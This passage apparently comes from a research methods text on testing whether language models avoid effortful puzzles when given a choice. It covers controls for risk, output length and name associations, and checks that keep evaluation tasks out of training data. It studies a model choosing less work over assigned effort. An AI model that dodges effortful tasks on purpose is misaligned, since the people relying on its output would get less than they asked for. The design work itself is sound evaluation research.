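A significant result would show that the model's choices depended on what it encountered in the session. It wouldn't show that the model was avoiding effort, because the model is also more likely to fail the hard puzzles. The high success rates limit how much actual errors can explain. In four practice puzzles, a model that solves 97% makes at least one error 11% of the time, and a model that solves 99% does so 4% of the time. If the model noticed every error, always avoided a name when only that name had produced one, and otherwise chose at random, it would make the easy first choice 54% of the time, well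 short of 62%.

But a model may avoid long puzzles because they seem risky, even if it has made no mistakes. To test this, the experimenter can run a separate set of episodes in which the program hides the answer tile of each three-move puzzle and lists two equally likely letters, so the model can get only about half of them right. The program also tells the model whether each answer was correct. If the model still prefers the three-move puzzles, avoiding failure can't be the reason. If it switches to the twelve-move puzzles, it prefers success to less work in this case, though it might still avoid work when success is equally likely.

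Output length is another possible reason for the preference, since reasoning length is an imperfect measure of effort. The experimenter can hold length constant by having the model copy out a passage after each three-move puzzle, so that it writes the same amount for both kinds of puzzle. A model that avoids long output would then lose its preference, while one that avoids following many moves would keep it. But copying is also tedious, so a lost preference would be ambiguous.

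If the model shows no preference, it may not have learned which name brings more work. The experimenter can check by copying each conversation just before the choice and asking in the copy which name's puzzles took more moves. Asking in the original conversation would draw the model's attention to effort before it chooses. If the model answers correctly 95% of the time but chooses evenly, it had the information and didn't use it to avoid work. If it answers at chance, the experiment couldn't have detected effort avoidance.

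A further condition could replace practice with a statement in the prompt that velmo puzzles take three moves and tarsu puzzles take twelve, much as Wang and colleagues stated the number of items. If the model avoids the longer puzzles only when the prompt states their length, its earlier even choices were not due to a general indifference to work. The experimenter could also replace the nonsense names with "tax form" and "riddle", again assigned by coin toss. If the model kept choosing "riddle" after practice in which it led to more moves, the name's associations from training data would be outweighing the model's experience with the puzzles.

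None of these conditions can show where the preference came from. The design prevents the model from using training knowledge to judge which puzzle is harder, but the model may still have learned from human writing that people prefer less work. It might notice the longer attempts in the conversation and act on that lesson. Testing this possibility would require changing the model's training, for example by comparing copies trained with and without text about avoiding work.

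### Choosing and keeping a held-out family

The design depends on a kind of puzzle the model hasn't already learned. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that are rare in the initial training text, unlikely to be targeted by later training, and simple and symbolic in form. They chose Befunge, a deliberately odd programming language in which arrows set the direction a pointer moves. GPT-4o predicted the output of short programs best when the pointer moved only from left to right, and did much worse when the pointer started at the right. Difficulty can therefore vary widely between programs of similar length that use the same few symbols.

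They infer that Befunge is unfamiliar from its small presence on the internet and do not measure how much of it was in the models' training data. Befunge is publicly documented, and languages of this kind are known for being difficult, so a model could have learned that Befunge is difficult without having seen many programs. The ring puzzle has a related weakness because its rules, like Befunge's, move a pointer in changing directions.

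Several checks can reveal familiarity, though none can prove that it is absent. If a model's training data is open, the experimenter can search it for puzzles with the same logic, not only the same wording. Any model can be shown a ring without the rules and asked for the answer. A model that had never seen the game should do no better than guessing, so a higher score would suggest that it already knew the rules. The experimenter should also show the model pairs of easy and hard rings, with the rules, and ask it to predict which ring will take more moves before working through either. This directly tests whether the model already knows what makes a ring hard, and the design needs its accuracy to be near 50%.

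A public generator is likely to fail these checks eventually. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, released programs that generate tasks in 28 families, including planning, logic and equations, with a setting that controls difficulty. They describe the collection as immune to benchmark contamination because every instance is new, but new instances don't make the kind of task unfamiliar, as with the Tower of Hanoi. A model trained on thousands of them may also have learned how difficulty changes with the setting.

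The release was meant for training and includes ten million examples for initial training, about five billion tokens, along with code for rewarding correct answers in reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of under 100 million parameters, adding such examples improved results on other reasoning tasks without harming ordinary language modelling, so developers have a good reason to use them. 80% of the examples are at the lowest difficulty setting, and the rest are at the next two. A model trained on them would have seen easy instances far more often than hard ones, so its familiarity would vary with difficulty.

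Keeping the code private helps, but testing a commercial model still sends the puzzles to its developer. The experimenter should access the model under terms that rule out training on inputs, and record which models were tested and when. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the code before the experiment would let others confirm later that it hadn't changed. Once the code is public, it is safer to assume that the puzzle family is in the training data of any model trained afterwards.

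To check for leaks later, the experimenter can write two task families at the start, match them on the first model's success rates, and set one aside. Each new model is then run on both. If the old family is now much easier than the reserved one, information about it may have leaked into the new model's training data. Each comparison also makes the reserved family somewhat less secret, so a long-running evaluation needs a steady supply of new families.
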